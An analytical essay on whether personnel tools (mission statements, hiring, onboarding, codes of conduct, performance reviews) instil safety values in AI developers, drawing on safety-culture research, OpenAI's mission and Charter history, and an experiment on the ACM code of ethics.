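# Mission statements, onboarding and performance reviews as tools for instilling safety values in AI developers

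## How companies try to shape what employees value

AI companies try to make their staff care about safety with ordinary personnel management tools: mission statements, hiring interviews, onboarding, codes of conduct, training courses and performance reviews. Nuclear-safety experts advising the International Atomic Energy Agency proposed similar tools for power stations in *Safety Culture* (1991), which asked operators for a written safety policy, training, and a system of rewards and sanctions.

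An AI company usually has tests for its models and procedures for releasing them, but these do not cover every decision a developer makes, so it may also want to instill safety values. Zohar and Luria (2005) write in *A Multilevel Model of Safety Climate* that procedures "rarely cover all situations", because people, machines and surroundings combine in too many ways, and one rule may require speed where another requires care. Tests have a similar limit. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, a review of what past disasters can teach AI developers, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) point out that engineers test a component under the conditions they thought of, and that a system can fail even when each of its parts meets its specification.

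One of their cases is a model that allocated care to high-risk patients in the United States. Its developers used past healthcare costs to estimate how ill patients were. Black patients spend far less on care than others with equivalent conditions, so the model underestimated their needs. Preventing this depended on someone noticing that the choice of variable mattered. But awareness of bias wasn't enough, since the developers had the risk explicitly in mind and still missed it.

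### The tools, in the order an employee meets them

A mission statement is a short public text about what a company exists to do. It can attract people who share the aim, and it gives staff a standard to cite when they disagree with a decision. OpenAI also has a Charter, a 2018 document that lists principles for carrying out its mission. The IAEA's advisers wanted nuclear operators to give every member of staff a more direct statement, a policy that puts plant safety above production and project schedules.

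Companies also use culture interviews, which test a candidate's values and way of working instead of technical skill, to keep out people who would not act on the company's priorities. According to Outlook Business, citing Axios, Anthropic has asked candidates how they would respond if a decision made for safety reasons caused the company's stock to fall sharply.

Onboarding introduces new employees to a company's work, rules and values. It is meant to influence newcomers while they are still learning what colleagues consider normal. An open textbook from KPU, a Canadian university, describes it as teaching them how things are done. New staff also receive the code of conduct, the written rules on how employees must behave, and the threat of discipline discourages them from breaking these rules.

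Recurring training repeats or updates the rules, on the theory that people forget and risks change. A performance review is a periodic assessment of an employee's work that commonly affects pay and promotion. A company that includes safety in the review hopes employees will attend to safety because they are assessed on it.

Zohar and Luria expect a supervisor's habits to govern conduct more closely than the formal personnel system does, because people give extra weight to consequences that are frequent and immediate. A supervisor's praise or irritation comes the same day, while a pay rise or annual rating comes late and rarely, and its link to any single act is uncertain. If they are right, a manager who sighs when an engineer asks for another week of testing can undo much of what the performance review is meant to encourage.

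### Selection, socialisation and incentives

These tools can work through three channels. Selection changes a workforce's values by changing who is in it. Socialisation changes people's values or habits after they join. Incentives reward or punish conduct through pay, promotion and discipline, and can change it without changing values.

The theory behind selection comes from the organisational psychologist Benjamin Schneider, who held that "the people make the place". AURA Lab's *Attraction-Selection-Attrition Framework* summarises his argument that people apply to organisations that suit them, organisations hire people who resemble their existing staff, and the workforce grows more alike over time as misfits leave. This similarity is a drawback for safety, because a company that hires only people who share its outlook may end up with nobody who sincerely disagrees. Kroll and colleagues want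 projects to include critics who dwell on the worst case, and they cite experiments in which an appointed devil's advocate had little effect when the dissent was not authentic.

Incentives can change what employees do without changing what they value. Zohar (2019), in slides for a symposium on occupational health, describes workers as inferring what is really rewarded from examples, such as whether Joe got his reward for meeting the deadline even though he broke safety rules. If he did, the shortcut becomes the rational choice, because its expected utility (the value of each possible result, weighted by its probability) is higher than that of working safely. Suppose that shipping on time earns an engineer 10 units of bonus and carries a 2% chance of a failure that would cost her 50. The shortcut is then worth 10 − (0.02 × 50) = 9 to her, so delay has to be worth more than 9 for her to prefer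 it. Lecturing her about the failure changes this calculation only if it changes her estimate of the risk or how much she minds the harm to others.

The three channels are hard to tell apart from outside the company. Suppose half of a company's 500 staff would delay an unsafe launch, and the company then hires 500 more people, 90% of whom would delay it. The share who would delay rises from 50% (250 of 500) to 70% (700 of 1,000), although nobody changed their mind. If the company also introduced a safety course that year, surveys before and after would show a gain of 20 percentage points, and people would probably credit the course.

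The company can reach the same 70% without hiring anyone. If the course persuades 100 of the 250 who would have launched, 350 of the original 500 now favour delay. If the company instead pays a bonus for delaying, and 100 people take it while still thinking delay foolish, the number who choose delay is also 350. Resignations change the share too. If 100 of those who would have launched resign, 250 of the remaining 400 favour delay, or 62.5%.

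It matters which of these happened, because employees who held back a launch for a bonus may go back to launching when the bonus ends. Careful hiring does nothing for a team whose members all joined years ago, and its effect fades if the company later recruits in a hurry from a wider pool. To find out which happened, a researcher has to follow the same employees over time, preferably alongside colleagues who did not take the course, and see whether the conduct continues after the reward ends.

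In *Matching People and Organizations*, Chatman (1991) followed 171 new auditors at eight of the largest US accounting firms and compared their values with those of their firms. Recruits whose values matched the firm's adjusted faster and were more satisfied with their jobs. This supports the idea that fit matters to a career, but it does not establish that a good fit makes anyone a more careful auditor, let alone a more careful AI developer.

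A single tool can also work through several channels. A performance review rewards people, but it also teaches them what the company wants and pushes some of them out. Even a culture interview socialises the person hired, who learns from the questions what her new employer wants to hear.

### Stated and practised values

A company's stated values are those it professes, while its practised values are those its decisions and rewards reveal. The distinction owes much to Chris Argyris, who studied management consultants for fifteen years. His *Teaching Smart People How to Learn* (1991) separates a person's "espoused theory", the rules she gives when asked how she acts, from her "theory-in-use", the rules an observer would infer from watching her. A gap between the two need not be hypocrisy, because few people know the theory they use, according to ALARA, an association for action research.

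Argyris's main example is a meeting at a consulting firm, where a manager wanted his team to learn from a project that had gone only fairly well. The manager brought in an outsider the team trusted, agreed to a tape recording and told the team to challenge him. They spent about three hours discussing his mistakes, but when he asked about theirs, they blamed the clients and the managers, even though they said they believed in continuous improvement. Argyris concludes that companies put too much faith in motivation, because the commitment they try to build through pay schemes, performance reviews and corporate culture does not stop employees from reasoning defensively. His close observation of one profession makes the gap between employees' stated values and their behavior credible, but it does not show how wide that gap is among engineers.

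Edgar Schein's *Organizational Culture and Leadership* (2010), which covers organisations in general, describes the same gap using three levels. The surface level consists of artefacts, meaning everything a visitor can see or hear, including charters and published lists of values. Beneath it are the beliefs and values that members profess, and at the bottom are basic assumptions so familiar that members no longer debate them. Under its "HP Way", Hewlett-Packard professed teamwork and consensus, but engineers in its computer division found that they had to be competitive and political to get ahead.

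Schein's *Coming to a New Awareness of Organizational Culture*, in MIT Sloan Management Review, argues that a professed value becomes an unconscious assumption when people act on it, it repeatedly solves their problem, and in time they stop noticing it. Schein adds that groups with a short history or a constantly shifting membership have weak cultures, and an AI developer that doubles its staff in a year comes close to this. He also allows that moral beliefs may be untestable, in which case they survive only because members confirm them to one another. Caution about a catastrophe that has never happened looks like such a belief, because no quarter's results will prove it right, while the cost of a delayed launch is visible immediately.

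Safety culture can be defined as the shared assumptions and habits that determine how an organisation treats risk. The IAEA's advisers defined it as the characteristics and attitudes which ensure that safety issues get "the attention warranted by their significance", ahead of everything else. A 1993 British definition, reproduced in Human Factors 101's *Safety culture*, adds competence and patterns of behaviour, so both definitions cover more than attitudes.

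Safety climate is a narrower concept. It is employees' shared perception of how much safety counts at work, which researchers measure by survey. Griffin and Curcuruto quote the usual wording, "shared perceptions with regard to safety policies, procedures and practices". *A useful safety culture framework*, from the British rail safety body RSSB, treats climate as the psychological side of culture. According to Zohar and Luria, employees perceive the priority that safety really has when it competes with speed, which may differ from its declared priority. Researchers therefore use climate surveys to try to identify the values practised at work by asking employees about them. Research in several industries has linked survey results to safety outcomes.

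Kroll and colleagues warn against assuming that a company can simply install values in its employees. They argue that culture can make it legitimate for a junior employee to overrule a senior one. Whether that decision stands depends on whether the organisation has already decided to accept a short-term loss.

### A ladder of evidence

Claims that a tool "works" can mean very different things. It helps to place them on a ladder, from weakest to strongest:

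1. Employees know the rule. A quiz can establish this.
2. They agree with it, as an anonymous attitude survey might find.
3. They say they would follow it, for instance in response to a vignette, a short written scenario that asks what they would do.
4. Observers or records show that they do follow it, ideally when it costs them something.
5. Fewer harmful outcomes occur.

Training completion rates stand below the first rung. A completion rate of 100% means that everybody reached the last page.

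The rungs rank evidence, and people need not reach them in order. Someone who follows a rule only for the bonus has reached the fourth rung without reaching the second. Argyris's consultants show that people can also reach the third without reaching the fourth. The same caution applies to a culture interview, in which a candidate describes what she would do and has every reason to please the interviewer.

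The top step can fail as well. Before the Challenger space shuttle exploded in 1986, a few engineers repeatedly warned against launching below the temperatures for which the rockets were designed. They acted as people in a good safety culture should, but, as Kroll and colleagues recount, pressure at NASA and its contractor kept their warnings from stopping the launch. For the gravest harms, a company may be unable to reach the fifth rung, because it cannot measure a reduction in events that have not yet occurred. The fourth rung is then the best evidence available.

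### What "safety" covers

AI companies use the word "safety" for at least four things. Harmful content means outputs such as hate speech or instructions for making a dangerous chemical. Information security concerns attackers who steal a model, poison its training data or break into the company's systems. Fairness and ethics includes bias and privacy. Catastrophic risk covers very large-scale harm, whether caused by terrorists with a model's help or by an autonomous system.

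Lin, Sun and Shroff (2025), in *AI Safety vs. AI Security*, propose using "safety" for unintended harm and "security" for deliberate attack. They illustrate the difference with a message sent over a noisy line. A checksum, a short number computed from the message, reveals accidental corruption. It can't reveal tampering by an intruder, who can alter the message and compute a matching checksum, so the sender also needs a secret key. The two problems call for different skills, and learning to deal with one does not teach staff to deal with the other.

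In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue instead that all research aimed at preventing or reducing harm from AI should count as safety research, though in practice many researchers reserve the term for catastrophic risks from future systems. Kroll and colleagues go further and reject that focus, because they think it draws attention away from how risk arises in systems already in use. There is a good case for using the broad definition to organise research, but it makes a company's training harder to judge, because a course about passwords would let a firm truthfully report that all its staff had taken safety training.

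Something close to this has already happened in an outside assessment, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which reviewed the safety frameworks that twelve AI companies have published. Eight companies scored 10% or lower on risk culture. Anthropic earned 50% on one part of it for committing to "mandatory periodic infosec training", which the reviewers credited as building risk culture for cybersecurity. An engineer could reach the fourth rung in cybersecurity by reporting every suspicious email she receives, without ever having to consider whether to hold back a launch.

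## OpenAI's mission statement and Charter, 2015 to 2026

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit research laboratory. It has stated its purpose in its certificate of incorporation, its yearly tax returns, the Charter of 2018, and a set of principles that its chief executive, Sam Altman, published in April 2026. The certificate has the most legal force, and the Charter is the most useful to an employee deciding how to behave. The public argument has mostly been about the word "safely", which OpenAI added to its tax return for 2022 and removed from the one for 2024.

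### The wording in the tax returns

Most tax-exempt organisations in the United States must file a yearly return with the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), called Form 990, that includes a brief description of their mission. *The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* (Willison, 2026) collects the descriptions OpenAI gave for the tax years 2016 to 2024. The nine returns contain six versions of the mission statement.

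| Tax years | The aim | "Safe AI technology" | "Safely" | "Unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016, 2017 | Advance digital intelligence in the way "most likely to benefit humanity as a whole" | Yes | No | Yes |
| 2018, 2019 | The same, without a sentence on community and openness | Yes | No | Yes |
| 2020 | The same, without "as a whole" | Yes | No | Yes |
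| 2021 | Build general-purpose AI that "benefits humanity" | Yes | No | Yes |
| 2022, 2023 | Build general-purpose AI that "safely benefits humanity" | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2024 | Ensure that artificial general intelligence "benefits all of humanity" | No | No | No |

In the first version, OpenAI also described itself as building AI "as part of a larger community" and said it wanted to share its plans and capabilities openly. That sentence is missing from the return for 2018. The tax year doesn't reliably show when OpenAI cut it, because the returns are completed months after the year ends. Siviq, a website that reproduces such filings, dates the signature on this one to November 2019. By then OpenAI had written in its Charter that safety and security concerns would lead it to publish less, and it had set up a for-profit subsidiary. Either could explain the change.

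OpenAI dropped "as a whole" in 2020, which changed little. The 2021 rewrite was more substantial. OpenAI's "goal" of advancing digital intelligence became a "mission" to build general-purpose AI, and OpenAI now intended to develop and deploy safe AI technology itself rather than help the world build it. The 2022 return added "safely", the 2023 return repeated the text, and the 2024 return cut the statement to one thirteen-word sentence.

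The word "safely" appeared in OpenAI's mission statement for only two tax years, starting three years after the for-profit subsidiary was created, so it was not a founding promise that OpenAI abandoned when it turned commercial. Every return up to 2023 did mention safe AI technology, however, so the 2024 edit removed the last reference to safety from the mission field. In *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, an article for Fortune, Gioino (2026) incorrectly wrote that every earlier filing had contained "safely". The wordings she reproduces show that only two did. They also show six versions of the statement, which makes five changes, not the six in her headline.

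The word "safely" still appears in OpenAI's 2024 *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax*. The description of the year's work includes the phrase "general-purpose artificial intelligence that safely benefits humanity" in a passage on why the nonprofit formed a Safety and Security Committee. Someone trying to remove the word altogether would presumably have removed it there too.

The short sentence was not new either. It appears in the Charter, and Clark (2018) used it that April when he testified to Congress about OpenAI's work. This fits OpenAI's restructuring announcement, quoted by Gioino, which says that the company had "rephrased" its mission and that the words and approach "changed to serve the same goal". In court papers of April 2025, OpenAI claimed to have had one mission since December 2015. That claim is defensible if a mission is a general aim, but the tax returns contradict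 it if a mission is a specific wording, since OpenAI gave the IRS five earlier versions.

OpenAI's account does less to explain the other deletion, which may matter more. Every return up to 2023 described an aim "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". An engineer whose manager wanted to skip a test to please investors could have quoted that phrase in reply. The manager could much more easily dismiss an objection based on a sentence about benefiting humanity. Alnoor Ebrahim, a Tufts University professor who noticed the new wording while reviewing the return, takes the two deletions together as a sign that OpenAI ranks profit above the safety of its products (*In new piece, Professor Alnoor Ebrahim explores OpenAI's corporate shift*). The timing supports his reading, because Altman signed the return on 17 November 2025, three weeks after OpenAI had settled the terms of a restructuring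 meant to attract investors.

Still, the edit is very unlikely to have changed what developers did. It appeared in the tax return of the nonprofit, which reported one employee for 2024. The people who build OpenAI's models work for its related companies, and few of them probably had any reason to read the nonprofit's return.

### What legal force the mission has

Willison explains that the IRS can use the mission field on the tax form to judge whether a charity is keeping to its mission and still deserves its tax exemption. But the governing version of the mission is in the nonprofit's certificate of incorporation, and editing a tax form does not amend that.

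OpenAI also made commitments about its mission to the state of California in October 2025, when it turned its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a business that must consider interests beyond those of its shareholders. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) records the terms on which the state agreed not to object. The company has the same mission as the nonprofit, which must approve any change to that mission in writing and give the Attorney General at least 21 days' notice before doing so. On safety and security issues, directors may consider only the mission, not the financial interests of stockholders. The nonprofit's Safety and Security Committee may demand precautions, up to halting a release, even where OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit the release.

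The idea behind "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return" therefore still applies to safety decisions, and it appears in a document with more force than a tax return. How much it restrains anyone depends on what "benefits all of humanity" means. If the directors must decide whether to hold a model back for three months of further testing, they may not consider the lost revenue, but they may consider what users lose by waiting. A director who expects the model to speed up medical research could argue in good faith that the mission favours release. Because the mission omits "safely", opponents can't cite it as a condition the release must meet and have to argue instead that the risk outweighs the benefit. Ebrahim expects that it will be hard to hold either board accountable for safety when neither organisation's mission mentions it.

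He is less convincing on control. He infers from the nonprofit's 26% stake that its board gave up nearly three-quarters of its control over the company, but the nonprofit holds special shares that let it alone appoint the company's directors. The overlap between the two boards is a better reason to doubt the nonprofit's control. According to Not For Private Gain (2026), a report by critics of the restructuring at two advocacy groups, nine of the nonprofit's ten directors also sit on the company's board, so they largely oversee themselves. The critics also note that OpenAI has never publicly said which decisions it counts as "safety and security" decisions.

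The memorandum gives employees no obvious means of enforcement. Its terms apply only to its parties, OpenAI and the Attorney General, so a developer who believes the company has strayed from its mission can cite the memorandum but has no evident right under it to compel a response. The only training it requires is for directors. Those who sit on both boards must attend a yearly session, led by the company's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers, on their duty to the mission as opposed to private interests. Not For Private Gain found no public confirmation that the session has taken place and did not expect any.

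### The Charter of 2018

In the Charter, OpenAI expanded its one-sentence mission into commitments under four headings. It defined artificial general intelligence (AGI) as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work".

- **Broadly distributed benefits.** OpenAI will use any influence over AGI for the benefit of all and avoid uses that harm humanity or "unduly concentrate power". It owes its primary fiduciary duty, the kind of loyalty a trustee owes to a beneficiary, to humanity. It expects to need a great deal of money and promises to minimise conflicts of interest among employees and stakeholders.
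- **Long-term safety.** OpenAI will do the research needed to make AGI safe, encourage others to adopt it, and under certain conditions help a rival to finish first.
- **Technical leadership.** OpenAI must be at the cutting edge of AI capabilities, because it thinks that policy work and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient.
- **Cooperative orientation.** OpenAI will work with other institutions and share research on safety, policy and standards, though it expects to publish less of its other work over time.

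OpenAI has committed to stop competing with a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" and start assisting it if that project comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does. Critics call this the stop-and-assist clause. OpenAI made the commitment because it feared that the last stage of AGI development would become a race with no time for precautions. The parties would settle the details case by case, but a typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

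The reasoning is that each developer in a race has a motive to skip tests, because a rival who skips them may win. A promise to join the leader removes one competitor when haste is most dangerous. This is also a lot to ask of staff, who might have to hand over their work so that another company could build what they had joined OpenAI to build. The Charter prepares them for this by stating that OpenAI would consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped others achieve the same outcome.

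On this point, OpenAI's 2024 tax return is closer to the Charter than its returns from 2021 to 2023, which said that its mission was to *build* general-purpose AI. That wording leaves little room for letting someone else build it. Not For Private Gain criticizes the company for still sometimes describing its mission as building AGI, and cites one of its job advertisements. The wording matters for selection because people who apply for the chance to build AGI may be less willing to stop than people who apply to make sure that it turns out well.

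The clause would be hard to apply. OpenAI names nobody to decide whether a rival is value-aligned, and it leaves the estimate of the rival's chances to itself, the company that would have to stop competing. Hao (2020), in *The Messy, Secretive Reality behind OpenAI's Bid to Save the World*, reported in MIT Technology Review that employees voted every year on when AGI would arrive and that their answers differed widely, with half the laboratory betting on 15 years or less. If one group of researchers gives a rival a 60% chance within two years and another gives it 30%, the first group would think the condition had been met and the second would think the rival was well short of it. Managers reluctant to stop could also cite the Charter's commitment to technical leadership, because a company that stops competing won't stay at the cutting edge for long.

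OpenAI has nevertheless presented the clause as a real restraint. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* describes the clause and a cap on shareholder returns as parts of a structure meant to align the company's incentives with a good outcome. The 2025 restructuring removed the cap.

### The principles of April 2026

*Our principles* (Altman, 2026) repeats the sentence about benefiting all of humanity, then sets out five principles: democratisation, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. It does not mention the Charter.

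| Subject | Charter, 2018 | *Our principles*, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| How people benefit | OpenAI uses its influence over AGI for everyone and owes its first duty to humanity | Everyone gets easy-to-use AI, and much more infrastructure brings its cost down |
| Power | Avoid uses of AI that concentrate power unduly | Resist concentration of power, and settle key decisions about AI democratically |
| A rival close to AGI | Stop competing and assist, if the rival is value-aligned and safety-conscious | No such commitment, though OpenAI expects to collaborate with other AGI efforts at times before going further |
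| Caution | Do the research that makes AGI safe, and avoid a race | Err on the side of caution when uncertain, and relax constraints as evidence comes in |
| Lifespan | A guide throughout the development of AGI | Open to revision, with an explanation of when, how and why |

The two documents focus on different dangers. The Charter contains a warning about concentrated power, but its only drastic commitment is a response to a race. Altman worries most about a future in which a handful of companies control superintelligence, and his remedy is to put capable systems into as many hands as possible. Someone who accepts this will see a delayed release as bad for safety as well as revenue, because it keeps the technology in few hands for longer. Altman does expect periods in which OpenAI must work with governments and other developers to solve serious alignment or safety problems before it proceeds,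 but he doesn't say what would trigger one, whereas the Charter's clause includes at least a rough trigger.

OpenAI was nervous about releasing the weights of GPT-2, an early language model. Altman now calls this "a misplaced worry", though he credits it with leading the company to iterative deployment, the practice of releasing systems step by step and learning from their use. A new employee could take this as a lesson about learning from experience, but could also conclude that the colleagues who urged caution over GPT-2 now look a little foolish.

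The new principles did not formally replace the Charter. Altman's text omitted the Charter's clause on stepping aside but did not withdraw it, and in September 2026 Not For Private Gain found the Charter still on OpenAI's website with the clause intact. *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing* (Desmarais, 2026), published by Euronews, therefore goes beyond the evidence in reporting that OpenAI "will no longer step aside" for a safer competitor. OpenAI's agreement with the California Attorney General requires the company to publish the Charter, which the agreement describes as the principles the company will use to carry out its mission.

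The 21 days' notice applies to changes in the company's mission, and the memorandum contains no matching rule for edits to the Charter. Not For Private Gain observes that OpenAI has said little publicly about how it regards the clause, and asks the company to explain how it has prepared. That request has become more pressing because, the same critics report, Altman said in a recent interview that he expected OpenAI to have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of 2026. If he is right, OpenAI's closest competitors probably have at least an even chance of doing the same within two years. Whether the clause applies would then depend on who is ahead and on whether OpenAI is prepared to call a competitor safety-conscious.

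### The Charter in pay, and a team to promote the mission

TNW's *OpenAI's flagging techno-utopianianism exposes tensions between business and public benefits* (2020) summarises what Hao found during three days at OpenAI's office. She described the Charter as "so sacred that employees' pay is tied to how well they adhere to it", and wrote that Greg Brockman, then chief technology officer, recited it "like scripture".

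Tying pay to the Charter adds an incentive to a document that otherwise relies on persuasion, but it is hard to decide what counts as adherence. At a yearly review, one engineer might have finished a more capable model ahead of schedule, which served technical leadership. Another might have held a model back for a month because she distrusted a test result, which served long-term safety. Both could claim to have followed the Charter, so their ratings would depend on which of these principles their manager cares about. If he rewards the first engineer and only thanks the second, their colleagues will learn what adherence means in practice, much as Zohar's workers learned from whether Joe got his reward.

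Hao saw a gap between what OpenAI professed in public and how it operated in private, and TNW adds that people can reinterpret such a document to suit the need for revenue. Her reporting is good evidence that the company took the document seriously as a management tool in 2020, but it does not establish that linking the document to pay led anyone to make a safer decision. To find out, a researcher would need the performance reviews and a record of what the reviewed employees did.

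In 2024 OpenAI gave a team the job of promoting its mission. Altman announced on 25 September that Joshua Achiam would lead it, the same day Mira Murati, the chief technical officer, announced her departure. In early 2026 the company broke up the team. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported that the team's seven employees had moved to other teams and that Achiam would become OpenAI's "chief futurist".

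In AI research, "alignment" usually means technical work to make a model pursue the aims its developers intend, but OpenAI's mission alignment team was there to promote the company's stated mission. OpenAI's best-known technical alignment group was the superalignment team, a separate body that Jan Leike co-led until 2024. Closing the mission alignment team therefore did not end a programme of research on controlling models. Ebrahim counts the closure among the signs that profit now outranks safety, but it is weaker evidence for that than the end of such a programme would be.

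The team's closure bears on whether OpenAI still tries to shape what its staff value. The seven members, now moved to other parts of the company, might carry the mission into more of its work, but their new managers might equally give them other things to do. A dedicated team at least makes somebody responsible for asking how a decision fits the mission. Without one, all staff share that responsibility, and in a busy company it can be neglected.

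### The mission in three conflicts

In November 2023 the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman. Nolan (2025), in *New 'OpenAI Files' report sheds light on deep leadership concerns*, attributes the decision to concerns about his leadership and his communication with the board, particularly over AI safety. Many employees revolted, Microsoft announced that it would hire Altman, and after a week he returned to OpenAI as chief executive.

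The board appealed to the mission when it removed Altman, the staff did the same when they demanded him back, and each had a case. The directors were accountable to the mission and not to shareholders, and a board that cannot trust what its chief executive tells it cannot judge whether his products are safe. Employees could reply that a ruined OpenAI would benefit nobody and would leave AGI to less careful developers, and they could cite the Charter's requirement that OpenAI stay at the cutting edge. Neither the mission statement nor the Charter settles which side was right. The staff prevailed because the board could dismiss Altman but could not run a research company without its researchers.

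The revolt is poor evidence of what employees valued, because their jobs, their pay and the mission all gave them reason to want Altman back. Hao had suggested in 2020 that the company was obsessed with keeping its employees' loyalty. If it succeeded, they may have been more loyal to their colleagues and leader than to the mission statement. *OpenAI's Soap Opera Collapse Bodes Ill for AI Benefiting Humanity*, an opinion piece in Scientific American, concluded more harshly that the nonprofit board had become "entirely subordinate to Altman", and that he was likewise subordinate to the investors who had restored him.

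Leike resigned in May 2024 over the company's priorities, and complained that his team had struggled to get the computing power it needed. Nolan recounts that Leike publicly accused OpenAI of letting safety culture and processes "take a back seat to shiny products". He moved to Anthropic, a rival co-founded by another former OpenAI executive, Dario Amodei.

Leike's complaint about computing power is more important than the remark about products. A developer has a limited supply, so product teams can't use what goes to safety researchers. How a company divides it between them shows the company's values in practice better than any wording on a tax return. Leike was a party to the dispute, and outsiders would need the company's allocation records to check his account, but he knew what his team had asked for and what it received.

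His case also shows a drawback of strong mission statements. They attract people who take the mission seriously, and those people are the first to notice when the company falls short of it. If they resign, the average commitment of the remaining staff falls. In Schneider's theory, misfits leave and the workforce grows more alike. That process would then work against safety, because a company can lose people over the same mission that attracted them, even if its mission statement stays the same.

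Testimony in *Musk v. Altman*, a lawsuit over OpenAI, provides evidence on the other side. Not For Private Gain quotes the transcript of the May 2026 testimony by Zico Kolter, who chairs the Safety and Security Committee. Kolter recalled two occasions when the committee had "sort of formally requested a delay of models", and many others when its questions before a final review had delayed one. He added that nobody had pushed back.

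This is better evidence than a statement of values because it concerns conduct, and delaying a model also delays revenue. It reaches the fourth rung on the ladder of evidence, at least on Kolter's word, and counts against the view that the nonprofit had become powerless after 2023. Kolter did not say publicly which models the committee delayed, for how long or why. Nobody can tell whether two formal requests amount to close supervision without knowing how many releases the committee let through.

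The conduct was also that of directors with authority to stop a release, not of a workforce that had absorbed a mission. The committee consists of part-time board members, and Not For Private Gain found no public sign that the nonprofit employs anyone to help it oversee the company. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified at the same trial that the company is the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety", and called the nonprofit a "grantmaking organization". The security incident of July 2026 occurred during testing, before there was a release to delay, and OpenAI has not disclosed whether anyone warned the committee of the failures that preceded it.

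## Do written codes and value statements change decisions?

The philosopher John Ladd doubted in 1985 that written codes change behavior much. *The Effectiveness of Business Codes* (Kaptein and Schwartz, 2008) quotes his argument that the people who most need a code will ignore it, and that good people already know what they ought to do. Ladd overlooks the well-meaning engineer who faces a question she has never considered, such as how much user data a program should record. A code might give her an answer, or a respectable reason to refuse her manager's request.

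### Software developers with and without a code

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), the world's largest computing society, describes its code of ethics as a basis for ethical decision making. It revised the code in 2018, for the first time since 1992. In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?*, McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill (2018) tested whether the code changes decisions, using 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers.

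Each participant imagined having just joined a fictional company as its lead developer. The researchers told 78 randomly chosen participants that the ACM code was the backbone of the company's culture, showed them a short version, and let them open the full text. The other 90 read only that strong ethical standards were the backbone. Everyone then worked through 11 vignettes in random order, choosing one of two actions or "unsure" for each.

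The researchers first asked people about ethical decisions they had made themselves, but interviewees struggled to recall any or seemed uncomfortable discussing them. The researchers therefore took most of the vignettes from questions programmers had posted online and from an earlier study of business students, and based others on news scandals.

One vignette resembles the dispute between Waymo and Uber, in which an engineer took Waymo's self-driving car code home and soon afterwards left for a competitor. The participant has work to finish and can either download the data to a personal hard drive and continue at home or stay longer at the office. Among the professionals, 84% chose to stay at the office, whether they had seen the code of ethics (41 of 49) or not (47 of 56). Students chose to stay even more often, at 27 of 29 with the code of ethics and 32 of 34 without it. The code of ethics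 had little room to improve these answers because most participants chose the careful option without it.

A vignette modelled on the Volkswagen emissions scandal gave the code more room to improve decisions. Volkswagen had sold diesel cars with software that recognised an official test and cut pollution only while the test lasted. In the experiment, 42 of the 105 professionals said they would build test-evading software. The share was 43% among those who had seen the code and 38% among those who had not, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Agreeing that ethics matters evidently gave them little guidance in this case, since 100 of the same 105 said that ethical behaviour was probably or definitely important for success in an organisation.

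McNamara and colleagues found no statistically significant difference on any of the 11 vignettes, for students or for professionals. Removing the two students who had barely looked at the code did not change this result. The earlier study of business students that they adapted also found no significant effect.

### How large an effect could the experiment have missed?

A small study can fail to detect an effect that exists. A study that splits 168 people into two equal groups and compares their average answers has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.43 standard deviations (2.8 × √(1/84 + 1/84) ≈ 0.43). A standard deviation measures how widely individual answers spread around the average. The 2.8 combines the usual 5% significance threshold with the 80% chance of detection.

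That figure makes the experiment look more sensitive than it was, because the researchers tested students and professionals separately. The same formula gives 0.55 for the professionals and 0.71 for the students, even before the researchers' correction for running so many tests. If half of the professionals would choose the safer action without a code, the code would have to raise that share to about 76% for the study to detect the effect reliably. On a vignette about the responsibility to report a problem, 71% of professionals who had seen the code picked the same answer, compared with 59% of those who hadn't, a gap that could be real or due to chance.

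The headline of NC State's 2018 press release, *Code of Ethics Doesn't Influence Decisions of Software Developers*, is stronger than the data support. The experiment makes a large effect unlikely but doesn't rule out a modest one. A code that changed the mind of one developer in ten would be well worth having, since printing it costs almost nothing, but detecting an effect of that size, such as a rise from 50% to 60%, would take nearly 400 people in each group.

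The control group had also read that the company had strong ethical standards, so the experiment measured what a detailed code adds to a one-line statement of values. Participants saw the code once, in a questionnaire, with no colleagues to discuss it with and no manager to enforce it. The researchers could check that students had opened the text but, for privacy reasons, did not track whether the professionals had.

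The answers were also hypothetical, so they are on the third rung of the ladder of evidence. People usually find it easier to say they would refuse a bad order than to refuse one in front of the person giving it.

More encouragingly, none of the 19 students who recognised the Volkswagen story behind the vignette would have built the software, whereas 12 of the other 44 would have. McNamara and colleagues suggest that developers might decide better if someone helped them see how their choices resemble well-known scandals. Anandayuvaraj (2022), in *Does ACM's code of ethics change ethical decision making in software development?*, a short review of the experiment, points out that the sample was small. The experiment also did not randomly assign students to know the story. Students who follow the news may be more careful to begin with, and those who recognised the case also knew that building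 the software had ended in disgrace.

The finding is suggestive at most for AI developers. The vignettes drawn from programmers' questions cover ordinary software work such as data collection, code quality and honesty to customers. Murphy-Hill told NC State that developers would face ethical questions about AI as well, but deciding whether to release a model after an ambiguous safety test differs from these problems. Few engineers have an intuition about that decision, which might make a code more useful but might equally make it harder to apply.

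### Why reviews of codes disagree

Kaptein and Schwartz collected 79 empirical studies of company codes, defined to include anything from detailed rules to a mission statement. In 35% of the studies, the researchers concluded that codes were effective. They found a weak positive relationship in 16%, no significant relationship in 33%, and mixed results in 14%. One study suggested that codes could do harm.

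The tally gives a careless survey the same weight as a careful experiment, so it shouldn't be read as a narrow win for codes. Kaptein and Schwartz trace much of the disagreement to method. In 61% of the studies, researchers asked people for their impressions of what happened at work, and questionnaires generally gave the most favorable results. In one survey, 91% of managers said they were satisfied with their own company's code. Another researcher asked one person at each of 650 companies whether the company's code helped to ensure sound conduct, and most said it did, though the person answering such a question may well have written the code.

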